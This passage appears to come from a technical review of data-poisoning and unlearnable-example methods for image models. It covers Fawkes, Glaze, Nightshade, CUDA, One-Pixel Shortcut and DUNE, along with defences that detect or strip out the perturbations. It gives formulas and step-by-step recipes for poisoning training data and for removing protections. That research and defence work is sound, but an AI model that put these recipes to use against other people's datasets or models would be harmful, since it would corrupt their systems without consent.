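The Bayes error of altered data limits accuracy only on altered data, so even a large and certain rise in it would not limit what a trainer can achieve on clean images. In the Gaussian example, the owner's noise raised the Bayes error for z to about 46%. A trainer with 10,000 noisy examples could still easily learn that a positive coordinate indicates z = +1, and would then classify 97.7% of clean examples correctly. The CIFAR-10 figures support this, because a Bayes error of 24.5% allows 75.5% accuracy and so cannot explain an accuracy of 28.12%.

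In the experiments, altering half of CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy to 69.68%. Accuracy was 91.16% with the clean half alone and 92.51% when the altered half carried error-minimizing noise instead. No other attack described here does comparable harm to an even mixture at 8/255; the parameter matching attack left accuracy above 91%. Averaged over all the proportions tested, the advantage over error-minimizing noise was only 8 points, so the even split seems unusually favourable to the attack. Other groups have yet to repeat the result.

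Some protection also survives adversarial training, which the theorem doesn't predict. Adversarial training reached 74.5% on the fully altered set, about 11 points below Tao and colleagues' result on clean data.

### Guarantees for the developer

A developer would want the opposite guarantee, a minimum accuracy on clean images that holds against any small poison. The closest result is Tao and colleagues' upper bound on the loss for the clean originals. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* lists certified defences as future work, and its theorems mostly describe how adversarial training can fail.

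One theorem shows that if a poisoner can make a dataset linearly separable within a budget ε, a budget of ε + η is enough to keep it separable even after adversarial training changes every image by up to η. In the paper's CIFAR-10 test, random class-wise noise at 8/255 let a linear classifier label 49,963 of 50,000 images correctly. A poison at 16/255 could therefore preserve a nearly perfect linear shortcut during adversarial training at 8/255, although the theorem doesn't prove that a deep network would use it.

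A related theorem does not require a separable poison to start from, but it requires a poison budget four times the victim's training budget. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, its conditions hold only when the training budget is at least about 48/255. The poison could then reach 194/255, which is a large perturbation.

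## Invisible changes aimed at face recognition and image generators

Anyone can download a program that adds small perturbations to their pictures before they post them. A group at the University of Chicago has released Fawkes for photographs of faces, and Glaze and Nightshade for artwork. These programs push each image toward the features that a network computes from another image, whereas Fowl and colleagues pushed each image toward the label of another class. Each user alters only a tiny share of what a company scrapes from the web, so the programs depend on those images supplying much of what a model learns about one person, artist or word.

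### Fawkes: a face with someone else's features

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, set out to stop companies from training on scraped photographs and then recognizing the same people in new ones. Such a company often starts with a feature extractor, a network that already turns faces into features, and then learns which features go with which name. For each photograph x, Fawkes looks for a perturbation δ that solves

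$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta),\ \Phi(x_T)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{DSSIM}(x,\ x+\delta) < 0.007$$

- $\Phi$ is a feature extractor that the user runs herself. The company may have a different one.
- $x_T$ is a photograph of another person. Fawkes draws some candidates from a public collection and picks the one whose features differ most from the user's.
- DSSIM, or structural dissimilarity, is SSIM turned round, so that identical images score 0.

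After training on the altered photographs, the company's model links the user's name to features close to the other person's. An unaltered picture from a street camera shows the user's real features, so the model returns the name of the person in its database whose features are closest to those. The other person doesn't have to be in the database, but it must contain enough people to supply a wrong match. In one test, protection worked 68% of the time with two people in the database and over 99% of the time with more than six.

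Shan and colleagues also tested three commercial services, using 50 photographs of one co-author for training and 32 for testing. With perturbations from an ordinary extractor, Microsoft's service didn't recognize the co-author in any of the test photographs, Amazon's failed on 34% of them, and Face++ recognized the co-author in all of them. With perturbations from an adversarially trained extractor, all three services failed on every photograph. But the poison of Fowl and colleagues did little damage when it was made with an adversarially trained model, so advice about which surrogate model to use doesn't carry over from one kind of poison to another.

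### Photographs stay the same while recognition improves

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that a user can't change the perturbation in a photograph once a company has scraped it, but the company can change its model at any time. They describe a game in which the user posts new pictures each round and the company trains on everything it has collected so far. If the company ever finds a model that resists the old perturbations, it can apply that model to the old pictures and ignore any later ones, because a face changes slowly.

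They tested this on photographs of 530 celebrities, with a different celebrity using the tools in each of 20 runs. Against a vulnerable extractor, the error rate was between 55% and 77% for people who had altered all their training pictures with Fawkes or a similar tool called LowKey, compared with 8% for unprotected people. The company in the experiment then ran some public photographs through the same tools and fine-tuned its extractor on both versions. After that, protected people were no harder to recognize than anyone else. A separate detector, trained in a similar way, picked out altered photographs with 99.8% precision and recall.

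A company could also wait for recognition methods that the perturbations don't fool. The original Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error only for the extractor it was designed against. An update in April 2021 caused a 100% error rate on its new target but failed against MagFace, a recognition method published a month before the update. Early users couldn't regain protection by switching to the update, because when half of a person's pictures carried the old perturbation and half the new one, the error on the update's own target was 6%. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against a newer kind of network that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned on faces.

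This is consistent with the survey by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, which notes that perturbations still transfer between networks after a decade of new architectures, because a fresh perturbation can fool a new network even where an old one can't. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used a set of 2015 networks to compute perturbations for ImageNet pictures. These perturbations worked on other networks of that period but hardly worked on later ones. A user who posts a photograph today needs a perturbation that will keep working on networks that haven't been built yet.

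The researchers used tidy, pre-aligned photographs, which helps the company. They also assumed that the user had altered every picture, an assumption in her favor because a single unaltered picture greatly weakened the protection. For most adults, the argument hardly depends on these experiments, since a company can use photographs that went online before any of these tools existed.

### Glaze: the same picture in another style

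For artists, the threat is instead that someone will generate new pictures in their style. Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from captioned pictures. An image encoder compresses each picture into features, the generator learns to produce features that match a caption, and a decoder turns features back into a picture. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) report in *Glaze* that a forger can fine-tune such a generator on as few as 20 of an artist's works, in under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

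Fawkes does poorly here. The features of a face recognizer mostly describe identity, but a generator's features must allow it to rebuild the whole picture, so they also record objects, positions and colours. A perturbation that shifts all of these uses up its budget on things that don't matter to the artist. Glaze concentrates on style by using a version of the same picture as its target:

1. Compare the artist's work with 1,119 candidate styles, and pick one at random from those moderately far away (between the 50th and 75th percentile of distance).
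2. Have Stable Diffusion redraw each artwork in that style, with the same subject and layout.
3. Perturb the original artwork until its features resemble those of the redrawn one.

The third step minimizes

$$\big\|\Phi(x+\delta) - \Phi(x_T)\big\|_2^2 \;+\; \alpha \cdot \max\big(\text{LPIPS}(x,\ x+\delta) - p,\ 0\big)$$

- $\Phi$ is now the image encoder of a generator, by default Stable Diffusion's.
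- $x_T$ is the redrawn artwork.
- $p$ is the perceptual limit, 0.05 in the main tests.
- $\alpha$ sets the penalty for exceeding the limit.

For comparison, *RAID* measured an average LPIPS of 0.09 for ordinary attacks at 8/255, although scores from different images and versions of LPIPS are only roughly comparable. Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,156 people from the art community. More than 92% were willing to post work altered at an LPIPS limit of 0.05, and almost a third would accept 0.2, at which the changes are plainly visible.

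Artists also rated imitations as failures in over 93% of cases when they were made from work protected with Glaze, compared with under 5% when the work was unprotected. When only a quarter of an artist's works carried the perturbation, the failure rate was still 87.2%. An imitation that looked bad counted as a failure, whatever its style. That suits an artist worried about competition, but a forger who fixes the quality of the output could lower the failure rate considerably.

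### Nightshade: a dog with the features of a cat

Glaze is aimed at a forger who fine-tunes a generator on one artist's work. *Nightshade*, by Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), is meant to corrupt the base model that everyone uses. That model trains on hundreds of millions of pictures, but few of them show any given thing. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of the nouns that the researchers checked each appear with fewer than 240,000 pictures. A poisoner who wants to spoil one word therefore only has to outweigh the pictures related to it.

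To make the word "dog" produce cats, Nightshade starts with real pictures of dogs whose captions fit the word closely. It has a generator draw typical cats, then perturbs each dog picture until its features resemble those of a drawn cat. The formula is the same as for Glaze, with the cat as $x_T$ and a limit of 0.07. The picture still looks like a dog and has a dog caption, so a person checking it will find nothing wrong. Each poisoned picture influences training more than an ordinary dog picture does, because the poisoned ones all change the generator in the same way, while ordinary ones vary a lot and change it in different ways.

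Shan and colleagues trained three pretrained generators further on 100,000 new pictures each, with poisoned pictures mixed in. With 100 poisoned pictures for one concept, an automated classifier failed to find that concept in 85% of the images from Stable Diffusion XL, compared with below 8% for clean generators. Using wrong captions alone took about 750 pictures to produce the same effect. The damage also spread to related words. After the same 100 pictures, the generator failed on the words most closely related to the poisoned one 76% of the time, and on unrelated words 5% of the time. When the poisoner computed the perturbations on a different generator from the one under attack, 200 pictures still made the attacked generator fail on the concept at least 72% of the time.

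The figure of 100 pictures applies to an update of that size. In another test, with a generator trained from scratch, the number of altered pictures needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the concept, and was about 2% of that number. The word "dog" appears with about 0.1% of the pictures in LAION-Aesthetic, or 600,000. If the same ratio held there, a poisoner would need 12,000 altered pictures of dogs, and more if clean pictures of puppies and other related things were counted.

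The small numbers of poisoned pictures that Nightshade is known for are enough to spoil one word, but damaging a whole generator takes many more. To do that, Shan and colleagues poisoned many concepts at once, with 100 pictures each. At 250 concepts, or 25,000 poisoned pictures, Stable Diffusion XL scored worse on image quality and on matching its prompts than a generator from 2017, even for words that nobody had targeted. If the clean part of the update stayed at 100,000 pictures, a fifth of the training data was poisoned, about the share that older availability attacks needed.

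### Imitation, sabotage and the price of scraping

People who talk about "poisoning AI" may want to protect one artist from imitation, damage a whole generator, or make scraping more expensive, and a tool can achieve one of these goals but not another.

Protection from imitation has to work against everyone who tries to copy an artist's style, since one good imitation model is enough to hurt her. Most of the pictures used to train such a model are her own, so she can alter a large share of them. Glaze is designed to provide this protection and has little effect on a base model. When Shan and colleagues adapted Glaze to corrupt a model's output for a particular word, they needed 800 pictures, about as many as when they used pictures with wrong captions.

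Sabotage works only if a company trains on altered pictures without noticing. The poisoner controls a small share of the data and doesn't know which of her pictures the company will collect.

A perturbation meant to make scraping more expensive can succeed even if the company detects it. Shan and colleagues argue that if a company detects Nightshade and discards the pictures, the perturbation has worked as an enforceable "do not train" label. Success then depends on whether cleaning the pictures costs the company more than leaving them alone or paying for a licence.

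### Whether a forger can still imitate protected art

The most careful independent test of protection against imitation comes from Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*. They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 18 protected works, either uncleaned or after one of four cleaning methods, mostly built from ordinary image-processing tools. They then generated pictures for ten prompts. Five online raters compared each result with an imitation made from the artist's unprotected work, and judged both style and quality. A score of 50% means the protection made no difference, and a score near 0% means it worked perfectly.

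Without any cleaning, imitations from Glaze-protected art scored about 30%, while the original Glaze evaluation implied a score of at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute the gap to small differences in the fine-tuning software, which an artist can't control. After the best single cleaning method, the median score was above 40% for all three tools. Glaze's developers had criticized an earlier removal method for working only on famous artists whose style the generator already knew, but here the median score was about the same for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%).

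When the researchers took the best of the four methods for each picture, imitations from protected art did at least as well as the baseline. This comparison somewhat favors the forger, because the baseline had only one attempt and, with five raters per comparison, the highest of four scores will partly reflect luck. But a real forger can also try several methods and pick the best result by eye. The protection's effectiveness also varied widely between artists, and an artist cannot check how well it works for her.

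The raters were recruited online and were not artists. Most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to join a study that might show the tools' limits. Artists might well spot flaws that online raters miss, but buyers of the imitations may miss them too.

In their original paper, Shan and colleagues warned that a future countermeasure might defeat Glaze, and they have kept updating it. Version 2.0 came out after the user study, and Hönig and colleagues found that it didn't stop their methods. Version 2.1, released in response to their findings, protects against those specific methods, by their account. In November 2026 Glaze's website, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, offered version 2.2. The release notice lists support for newer graphics cards but no stronger protection. No update can protect pictures that a forger has already saved, so the objection to Fawkes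 also applies to Glaze. The objection is weaker for Glaze in one respect, because many artists change their style over the years and care less about the theft of an old one.

General image models have since made cleaning easier. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need…*, used ordinary image-editing models, without adapting them to the perturbation, against six protection and watermarking schemes. The six included Mist but not Glaze or Nightshade. In one test, they fine-tuned a generator on 19 Mist-protected paintings by Van Gogh. An automated classifier ranked his style in its top three for 1.3% of the resulting pictures. That figure rose to 74.6% after cleaning with an open image-editing model, and to 48.2% after cleaning with an older method designed for this purpose. Even after the best cleaning, the classifier ranked Van Gogh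 first for only 4.1% of the pictures, so the imitations were far from perfect.

Pleimling and colleagues also found that larger and newer models generally removed more of the protection. They tried to design perturbations that would survive the cleaning model by including it in the calculation. For a scheme that protects faces from manipulation, only 17% of the images withstood the attack.

### Detecting and removing the perturbation

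A company that scrapes millions of pictures needs a cheap, automatic defense against poisoned ones. Shan and colleagues had tested several filters against Nightshade and found them weak. One, which checks whether a picture matches its caption, caught 47% of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones. But anyone can download Nightshade and produce as many examples as they like. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on such examples. It identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. According to the University of Cambridge, LightShed recognizes an altered picture, estimates the perturbation from what it has learned, and removes it.

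*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) suggests why this works. The study compared the features that LightShed computes for nine pictures in four versions each: clean, with Glaze, with Nightshade, and with Nightshade followed by Glaze. The four versions of each picture stayed close together, so the perturbations hadn't made them look like different pictures to the detector. But within each group, the clean and Nightshade versions formed separate clusters, and the two versions that ended with Glaze overlapped. The perturbations also followed the main directions of lines and edges in the picture instead of spreading out like random noise.

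A detector can learn a regular pattern of this kind. Martin and colleagues report that applying both tools made the pattern easier to detect, so an artist who uses both for extra safety may end up less safe. The sample is small, and most of the findings come from looking inside a single detector, which is weak evidence of what another detector would pick up.

The evidence on removal is less clear than the evidence on detection. Pleimling and colleagues showed people pairs of cat pictures, one from a generator trained on unprotected images and one from a generator trained on Mist-protected images that LightShed had cleaned. The raters preferred the unprotected version in over 85% of pairs, and the researchers concluded that LightShed fails to remove Mist. But the same raters showed no significant preference between the unprotected version and the uncleaned Mist version, so LightShed's cleaning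 may have damaged the pictures more than Mist did. With 15 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect of Mist.

Detection affects the cost of scraping more than removal does. Artists who wanted to stay out of the training data succeed if a company discards every picture that a detector flags, but they gain little if it can restore the pictures well enough to train on them. The company also needs less computation per picture, since a detector of this kind processes each one once, whereas Nightshade takes 500 optimization steps, or about 94 seconds on a graphics card, to alter it. None of these studies measured what filtering or cleaning would cost a company at full scale, or compared that with the price of a licence.

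### Evidence from commercial services

The developers tested two of the three tools on commercial systems, Fawkes on face recognition and Glaze on image generation. For the Glaze test, in 2023, Shan and colleagues uploaded work by 23 artists to scenario.gg, a service that fine-tunes a generator on a customer's pictures. Artists rated the protection successful in about 92% of cases with Glaze and about 7% without it. The researchers didn't know which model the service used, so this was a fairer test than one on their own software, but the service made no attempt to clean the pictures.

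There is no comparable result for Nightshade. None of the studies described here measured damage from it to a commercial generator in public use. Shan and colleagues poisoned open generators and one they trained themselves, and they chose how many poisoned pictures went in. People downloaded the program 250,000 times in its first five days, but the download count doesn't show how many altered pictures reached a company's training data or survived its filters. An outsider could look for words that a generator draws worse after an update, but could hardly tell whether poison was the cause without access to the training data.

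## What larger and visible poisons gain and lose

The perturbations described so far are meant to be hard to see, and the most successful defences rely on their small size. A poisoner can escape some of those defences by making larger or more visible changes. But size alone explains little of the difference, and how the change is arranged within the picture often matters more.

### Raising the budget

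Dolatabadi and colleagues tested their cleaning method, AVATAR, on larger perturbations. They perturbed four randomly chosen CIFAR-10 classes with budgets between 4/255 and 32/255, cleaned all the images with a diffusion model and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. Cleaning helped less as the budget grew, while the perturbations became "extremely visible". Their theorem doesn't explain much of this effect, which they see as support for it, because even a budget of 32/255 adds only about 3% to the quantity inside the theorem's logarithm.

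*Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) enlarged several poisons and then cleaned them with AVATAR. Raising the Euclidean length of synthetic noise made of uniform patches from 1 to 4, where the typical change is 18 levels out of 255, lowered accuracy after cleaning from 81.15% to 41.70%. Doubling the budget for class-targeted adversarial examples to 16/255 left accuracy after cleaning at about 89%. The comparison isn't quite even because the patch noise grew more, but AVATAR's diffusion model probably also keeps broad patches as part of the scene while it replaces fine speckle. On photographs of faces altered at 16/255, patch noise was the only one of four poisons that still worked after AVATAR, and it left a noticeable pattern on the faces.

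Yu, Wang and colleagues' own method still worked against the enlarged patch noise. It trains a variational auto-encoder on the poisoned images, with an added part that learns a code for each class and uses it to estimate the perturbation. After subtracting the estimates, they reached 86.43% accuracy on the enlarged noise, about five points below their result on the smaller version.

### When the clean original is out of reach

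A larger change can put the clean original beyond the victim's training budget, so the guarantee behind adversarial training no longer applies. But the defence can still work. In Yu, Wang and colleagues' tests, adversarial training at 8/255 reached 83.46% accuracy on adversarial examples made at 16/255 and 79.10% on the enlarged patch noise. To defeat adversarial training more thoroughly, researchers changed the kind of alteration as well as its size.

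### A different blur for each class

Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023), in *CUDA*, blur every image with a filter that depends on its class. A filter is a small square of numbers that replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. For each class, the poisoner sets one randomly placed number in the square to 1 and draws the others at random between 0 and a blur parameter, 0.3 for CIFAR-10. The altered image is

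$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x * s_y}{\max(x * s_y)}$$

- $x$ is the original image and $s_y$ the filter for its class $y$.
- $*$ stands for sliding the filter over the image (convolution).
- Dividing by the largest value brings the pixels back into the range from 0 to 1.

The blur can change pixels a lot and still leave the picture readable because it concentrates its effect on outlines, which look soft rather than speckled. Suppose a row of pixels goes straight from black (0) to white (1), and the filter is (0.3, 1, 0.3). The last black pixel becomes 0.3, the first white one 1.3, and white pixels further from the edge 1.6. After division by 1.6, the last black pixel is at about 0.19, a change of 48 levels, or six times the usual budget. Pixels away from the edge haven't changed.

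A ResNet-18 trained on the blurred CIFAR-10 images had 18.48% clean test accuracy, compared with 94.66% when trained on clean images. Adversarial training raised the 18.48% to 44.4% when it limited the change to each pixel, and to 51.14% when it limited the Euclidean length of the change. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 8.96% without adversarial training, 40.08% with the per-pixel limit and 20.58% with the Euclidean limit. Blurring all of CIFAR-10 took 10.8 seconds, whereas generating robust error-minimizing noise took 22.6 hours.

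Sadasivan and colleagues argue that a victim can't undo the blur without the clean images, because the filters come from a secret key. They assume that the owner deletes the originals after publishing the blurred copies, which few photographers would do. As with class-wise noise, one leaked original would let the victim undo the poison for the whole class, because the filter has only a few unknown numbers and the image has thousands of pixels from which to work them out.

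The victim may not need an exact inverse. Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, sharpened the blurred images and filtered their frequencies, ordinary image-processing steps that need neither the key nor a generative model. Models trained on the processed images were substantially more accurate than adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the ImageNet subset.

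### One pixel per image

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, went to the other extreme and altered a single pixel in each image, with no limit on how far it could move. All images of a class get the same colour at the same place. The poisoner chooses both without a neural network:

1. List every position in the image with each of eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each either zero or at full strength. A CIFAR-10 image gives 32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192 combinations.
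2. For each combination, measure how much the pixel would change in every image of the class. Divide the average change by its variance.
3. Apply the combination with the highest score to the whole class.

The score is higher for a pixel that changes a lot in every image, such as a black dot where the class usually has bright sky. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images reached 15.56% clean test accuracy, against 94.01% after clean training. Accuracy was 11.45% for DenseNet-121 and 18.21% for a small vision transformer. When Wu and colleagues swapped the pixels between images, the poisoned ResNet-18 predicted the class associated with the pixel 72.43% of the time. In the same test with error-minimizing noise, it predicted the class associated with the noise 48.97% of the time.

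Whether this poison counts as large depends on the measure. If one pixel changes by the full range in all three colours, the Euclidean length of the change is √3 ≈ 1.73, almost exactly the maximum for a CIFAR-10 perturbation limited to 8/255 per value. But the largest change to a single value is about 32 times as big. Adversarial training with a limit of 8/255 per value can't restore that pixel, and a limit high enough to do so would let the attack used in training replace the entire image.

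Adversarial training does poorly here, but reported accuracies differ widely. Yu, Wang and colleagues report 9.48%, below the 22.03% they got from ordinary training. Adversarial training probably did worse because it suppresses faint but real evidence about the object while leaving the pixel as reliable as before. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, report 40.28% for the same poison and defence. Wu and colleagues also combined the pixel with error-minimizing noise, and adversarial training on that mixture reached 10.61%.

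The pixel is much weaker against other defences. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recovered 80.87% with JPEG compression and 88.98% with orthogonal projection. Orthogonal projection suits this task well because a bright pixel at a fixed position is about as simple as a linear pattern can be.

### A few examples with no size limit

A classical poisoner, who inserts only a few examples, can compensate by making larger changes. In the Gaussian example, the poisoner subtracted 0.02y from the weak features of every training example. Suppose the victim sets her weights by averaging 50,000 examples. The poisoner could produce exactly the same weights by subtracting 1,000y from the weak features of one example and leaving the rest unchanged. Accuracy would again fall from about 98% to about 11%.

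That single example would lie a thousand standard deviations from the rest, so the simplest range check would expose it. In images, a pixel value can also change by at most 255 levels, about 32 times the usual budget. Even if the victim only averaged pixels, the poisoner would need about 1,600 images to match a perturbation of 8/255 on all 50,000, and those images would be unrecognizable.

Deep networks are harder to damage in this way. Dolatabadi and colleagues describe classical poisons as often weak against neural networks, and Wu and colleagues add that these poisons can't lower accuracy enough. This is probably because a deep network has enough parameters to memorize a few odd examples without changing its answers elsewhere. Adversarial training's guarantee doesn't cover inserted examples, which have no clean originals nearby, but most of the training data is still clean, and the network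 learns the right patterns from it.

### Adding a colour shift

DUNE, the poison made by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, combines a small perturbation with a change of colour. The perturbation is similar to Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poison and has the same limit of 8/255. The colour change adds one constant to all the red values in an image, another to the green and a third to the blue, with the same three constants for every image of a class. A search procedure tries many sets of constants and moves toward those that best make the surrogate predict the wrong class, with a penalty for sets that make image-similarity scores too poor. Both parts use five saved versions of the surrogate instead of one.

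These are the clean test accuracies that Wang, Zhang and colleagues report for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Error-minimizing noise | One pixel | CUDA | DUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.26% | 25.32% | 25.48% | 13.26% |
| Adversarial training | 69.72% | 40.28% | 49.32% | 24.96% |
| Random alterations chosen to raise the loss | 82.08% | 46.55% | 40.78% | 19.55% |
| Orthogonal projection | 64.37% | 88.98% | 28.66% | 12.81% |
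| Greyscale | 89.09% | 27.33% | 22.89% | 10.18% |
| JPEG | 78.91% | 80.87% | 43.31% | 28.88% |
| ECLIPSE (cleaning with a diffusion model) | 82.07% | 61.47% | 34.18% | 57.49% |
| COIN (a random transformation designed against blur) | 19.49% | 79.09% | 72.02% | 19.21% |

CUDA holds accuracy below 50% against every defence except the one designed for it, which reaches 72.02%. DUNE lowers accuracy further, to an average of 23.29% over the eight rows and 22.77% for another architecture, VGG19. The abstract's range of 14.95% to 50.82% is how many percentage points lower average accuracy is with DUNE than with rival poisons, not the accuracy itself.

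DUNE combines a small perturbation with a colour shift, so a victim who removes one still has the other in her data. With a single surrogate, the small perturbation alone left 80.66% accuracy after JPEG compression, which removes fine texture, but only 18.68% after conversion to greyscale, which removes colour. The colour shift alone left 47.25% after JPEG and 70.93% after greyscale.

She can also remove both. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues rescaled the colour channels of each image separately and then applied JPEG compression, accuracy on DUNE rose to 67.97%. These two simple operations did much better than any single defence in the table, though they restored accuracy to about 80% on older poisons. The seven defences don't include the auto-encoder of Yu, Wang and colleagues, which is designed to detect patterns shared within a class and would be a natural test for a tint of this kind.

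### A better fit instead of a larger change

A poison can also survive more training methods without exceeding the usual budget. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) studies victims who start from a pretrained network and freeze its early layers. A ResNet-18 trained on images with autoregressive noise reached 79.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the first two of its four blocks were frozen, but 12.41% when the last two were frozen instead. The early layers of a pretrained network respond mainly to patterns common in natural pictures, so they let little of the noise through.

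Their method shapes the noise to get through those layers. The channels in the title are feature channels inside the network, not colour channels. While the surrogate trains on perturbed images, a penalty keeps the correlations between its early channels close to those that a frozen reference network computes for the clean images. The poisoner then adjusts the noise, within 8/255, to lower the surrogate's loss. Networks trained from scratch reached 12.34%, about the same as with older poisons. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, with their earliest layers frozen, reached 32.96%, compared with 46.88% to 66.77% for seven older methods. All the methods had the same noise budget, so a larger budget can't explain the improvement.

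### What the owner gives up and what a checker can see

An owner has to decide how much damage to her pictures she will accept. Sadasivan and colleagues faced this choice when they tried to break CUDA by training a model to undo the blur. The protection held up against this attack at the two stronger of their three blur settings, and they chose the weaker of those two to keep the pictures clearer. A class-wise design also requires people to coordinate. If many people photograph the same kind of bird and each picks a different filter or pixel, no single pattern marks the class. The design suits face recognition better, because one person may control most of the pictures in her class.

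A person who checks pictures against their labels one at a time may still miss these poisons, because the labels are correct, the objects are recognizable, and photographs on the web are often soft or tinted. Someone who looks at a few dozen pictures from each class together might notice a suspicious pattern, such as all the frogs being blurred in the same direction or having a magenta dot in the same corner. Averaging the pictures in each class, which also exposes class-wise noise, would show the dot even more clearly. It would also show a tint if the class is normally photographed in similar light.

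Looking at a sample works less well when only a few poisoned examples have been inserted, even if they are grotesque. A random sample of 100 images contains no poison 37% of the time if 1% of the dataset is poisoned, and 90% of the time if 0.1% is. The checker then needs software to search the whole dataset for outliers, which is easier when the examples are more extreme.

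## Large changes that hide one attribute and keep another

Someone who shares photographs for one purpose but not another needs the recipient's model to keep working for the first, unlike someone who adds a visible dot or tint to training images to spoil a model. In *Maximal adversarial perturbations for obfuscation*, Ilanchezian, Vepakomma and colleagues (2019) tried to change photographs of faces so heavily that neither people nor models could tell the person's race, while a model could still predict gender. They called these adversarial perturbations maximal, in contrast to the minimal ones in ordinary attacks.

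### One network with two outputs

The method starts with VGG-16, an older convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. After the third block of layers, the network splits in two. A short branch predicts race, the attribute to hide, and the rest of VGG-16 predicts gender, the attribute to keep.

1. Train both branches on UTKFace, a collection of over 20,000 face photographs with labels for age, gender and ethnicity. The loss is α₁L₁ + α₂L₂, a weighted sum of the losses for the two attributes.
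2. Compute the gradient of the race loss alone.
3. Use FGSM or PGD to raise the race loss, with a budget between 0.2 and 0.5.
4. Give the altered photographs to separate models that learned from unaltered ones, and measure their accuracy on both attributes.

On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.2 is 51 brightness levels and 0.5 is about 128, roughly 6 and 16 times the standard budget of 8/255. That scale may not apply here, because the paper describes adding the perturbation to the features just before the fork. It also shows altered photographs, but doesn't explain how a change to the features becomes a change to the pixels.

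The attack does not use the gender loss in step 3, so gender stays predictable only to the extent that it depends on different features from race.

Before any change, the test models had 87% accuracy on race and 97% on gender. These are all the results afterwards:

| Attack | Budget | Loss weights α₁, α₂ | Test model | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.2 | 1, 1 | VGG-16 | 0% | 72.9% |
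| PGD | 0.2 | 1, 1 | VGG-19 | 30% | 54% |
| FGSM | 0.3 | 1, 0.00001 | VGG-16 | 40% | 65% |
| FGSM | 0.4 | 1, 0.00001 | VGG-16 | 40% | 58% |
| FGSM | 0.5 | 1, 0.00001 | VGG-16 | 40% | 54% |

### Problems with the figures

Only the first row looks like a success, and even there gender accuracy fell by 24 points. Random guessing would get about 50%, so in the two rows with 54% the attribute meant to be kept can barely be predicted. When Ilanchezian and colleagues tested the same PGD settings on VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, race became easier to predict and gender harder. An owner wants the opposite, and rarely chooses which model the recipient uses.

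The race figures also don't fit together. The paper reports that after the perturbation 82.92% of a clean-trained model's race predictions were the most common race, and that 39.2% of the people really belonged to that group. Those two shares add up to more than 100%, so they must overlap:

$$82.92\% + 39.2\% - 100\% \approx 22.1\%$$

At least 22.1% of the predictions were therefore correct, so the 0% must come from a different set of predictions. A figure caption gives race accuracy under FGSM as 21%, which is also below that minimum. The table lists 40% for all three FGSM runs.

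Ilanchezian and colleagues treat the 82.92% as evidence that they reached their target. A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer is certainly no longer useful for predicting race. But this model had never seen such pictures, so its failure is weak evidence of what a different model could learn from them. The target for race accuracy should also be 39.2%, which is what always guessing the most common race would achieve, rather than 0%. The FGSM runs come close to 39.2%, but they also greatly reduce gender accuracy.

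The claim about people rests on a few example images. The paper reports no test in which viewers tried to name anyone's race.

The paper's largest gap, which it acknowledges, is that all its test models were trained on clean data. It describes the experiments as intermediate steps toward perturbations that would also limit a model trained on the altered photographs. In the Gaussian example, reversing a coordinate fooled a fixed model, but a retrained model kept its full accuracy.

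### Type I and Type II attacks

Keeping a model's answer while changing what people see is an attack in its own right. Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, compared it with the ordinary kind, using f₁ for the model under attack and f₂ for a reference judge, such as a group of people:

$$\text{Type II:}\ \ f_1(x') \neq f_1(x),\ \ f_2(x') = f_2(x) \qquad\quad \text{Type I:}\ \ f_1(x') = f_1(x),\ \ f_2(x') \neq f_2(x)$$

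The names come from statistics. Suppose a model detects handwritten 3s. A Type II attack makes it miss a 3 that people can still read, which is a false negative, or Type II error. A Type I attack turns the 3 into an 8 that the model still accepts as a 3, which is a false positive, or Type I error.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding Visual Information via Obfuscating Adversarial Perturbations*, restated the contrast as two optimization problems, which in slightly adapted notation are:

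$$\text{Type II:}\ \ \max_{x'} \|f(x') - f(x)\| \ \text{ with } \|x'-x\| < \varepsilon \qquad\quad \text{Type I:}\ \ \max_{x'} \|x'-x\| \ \text{ with } f(x') = f(x)$$

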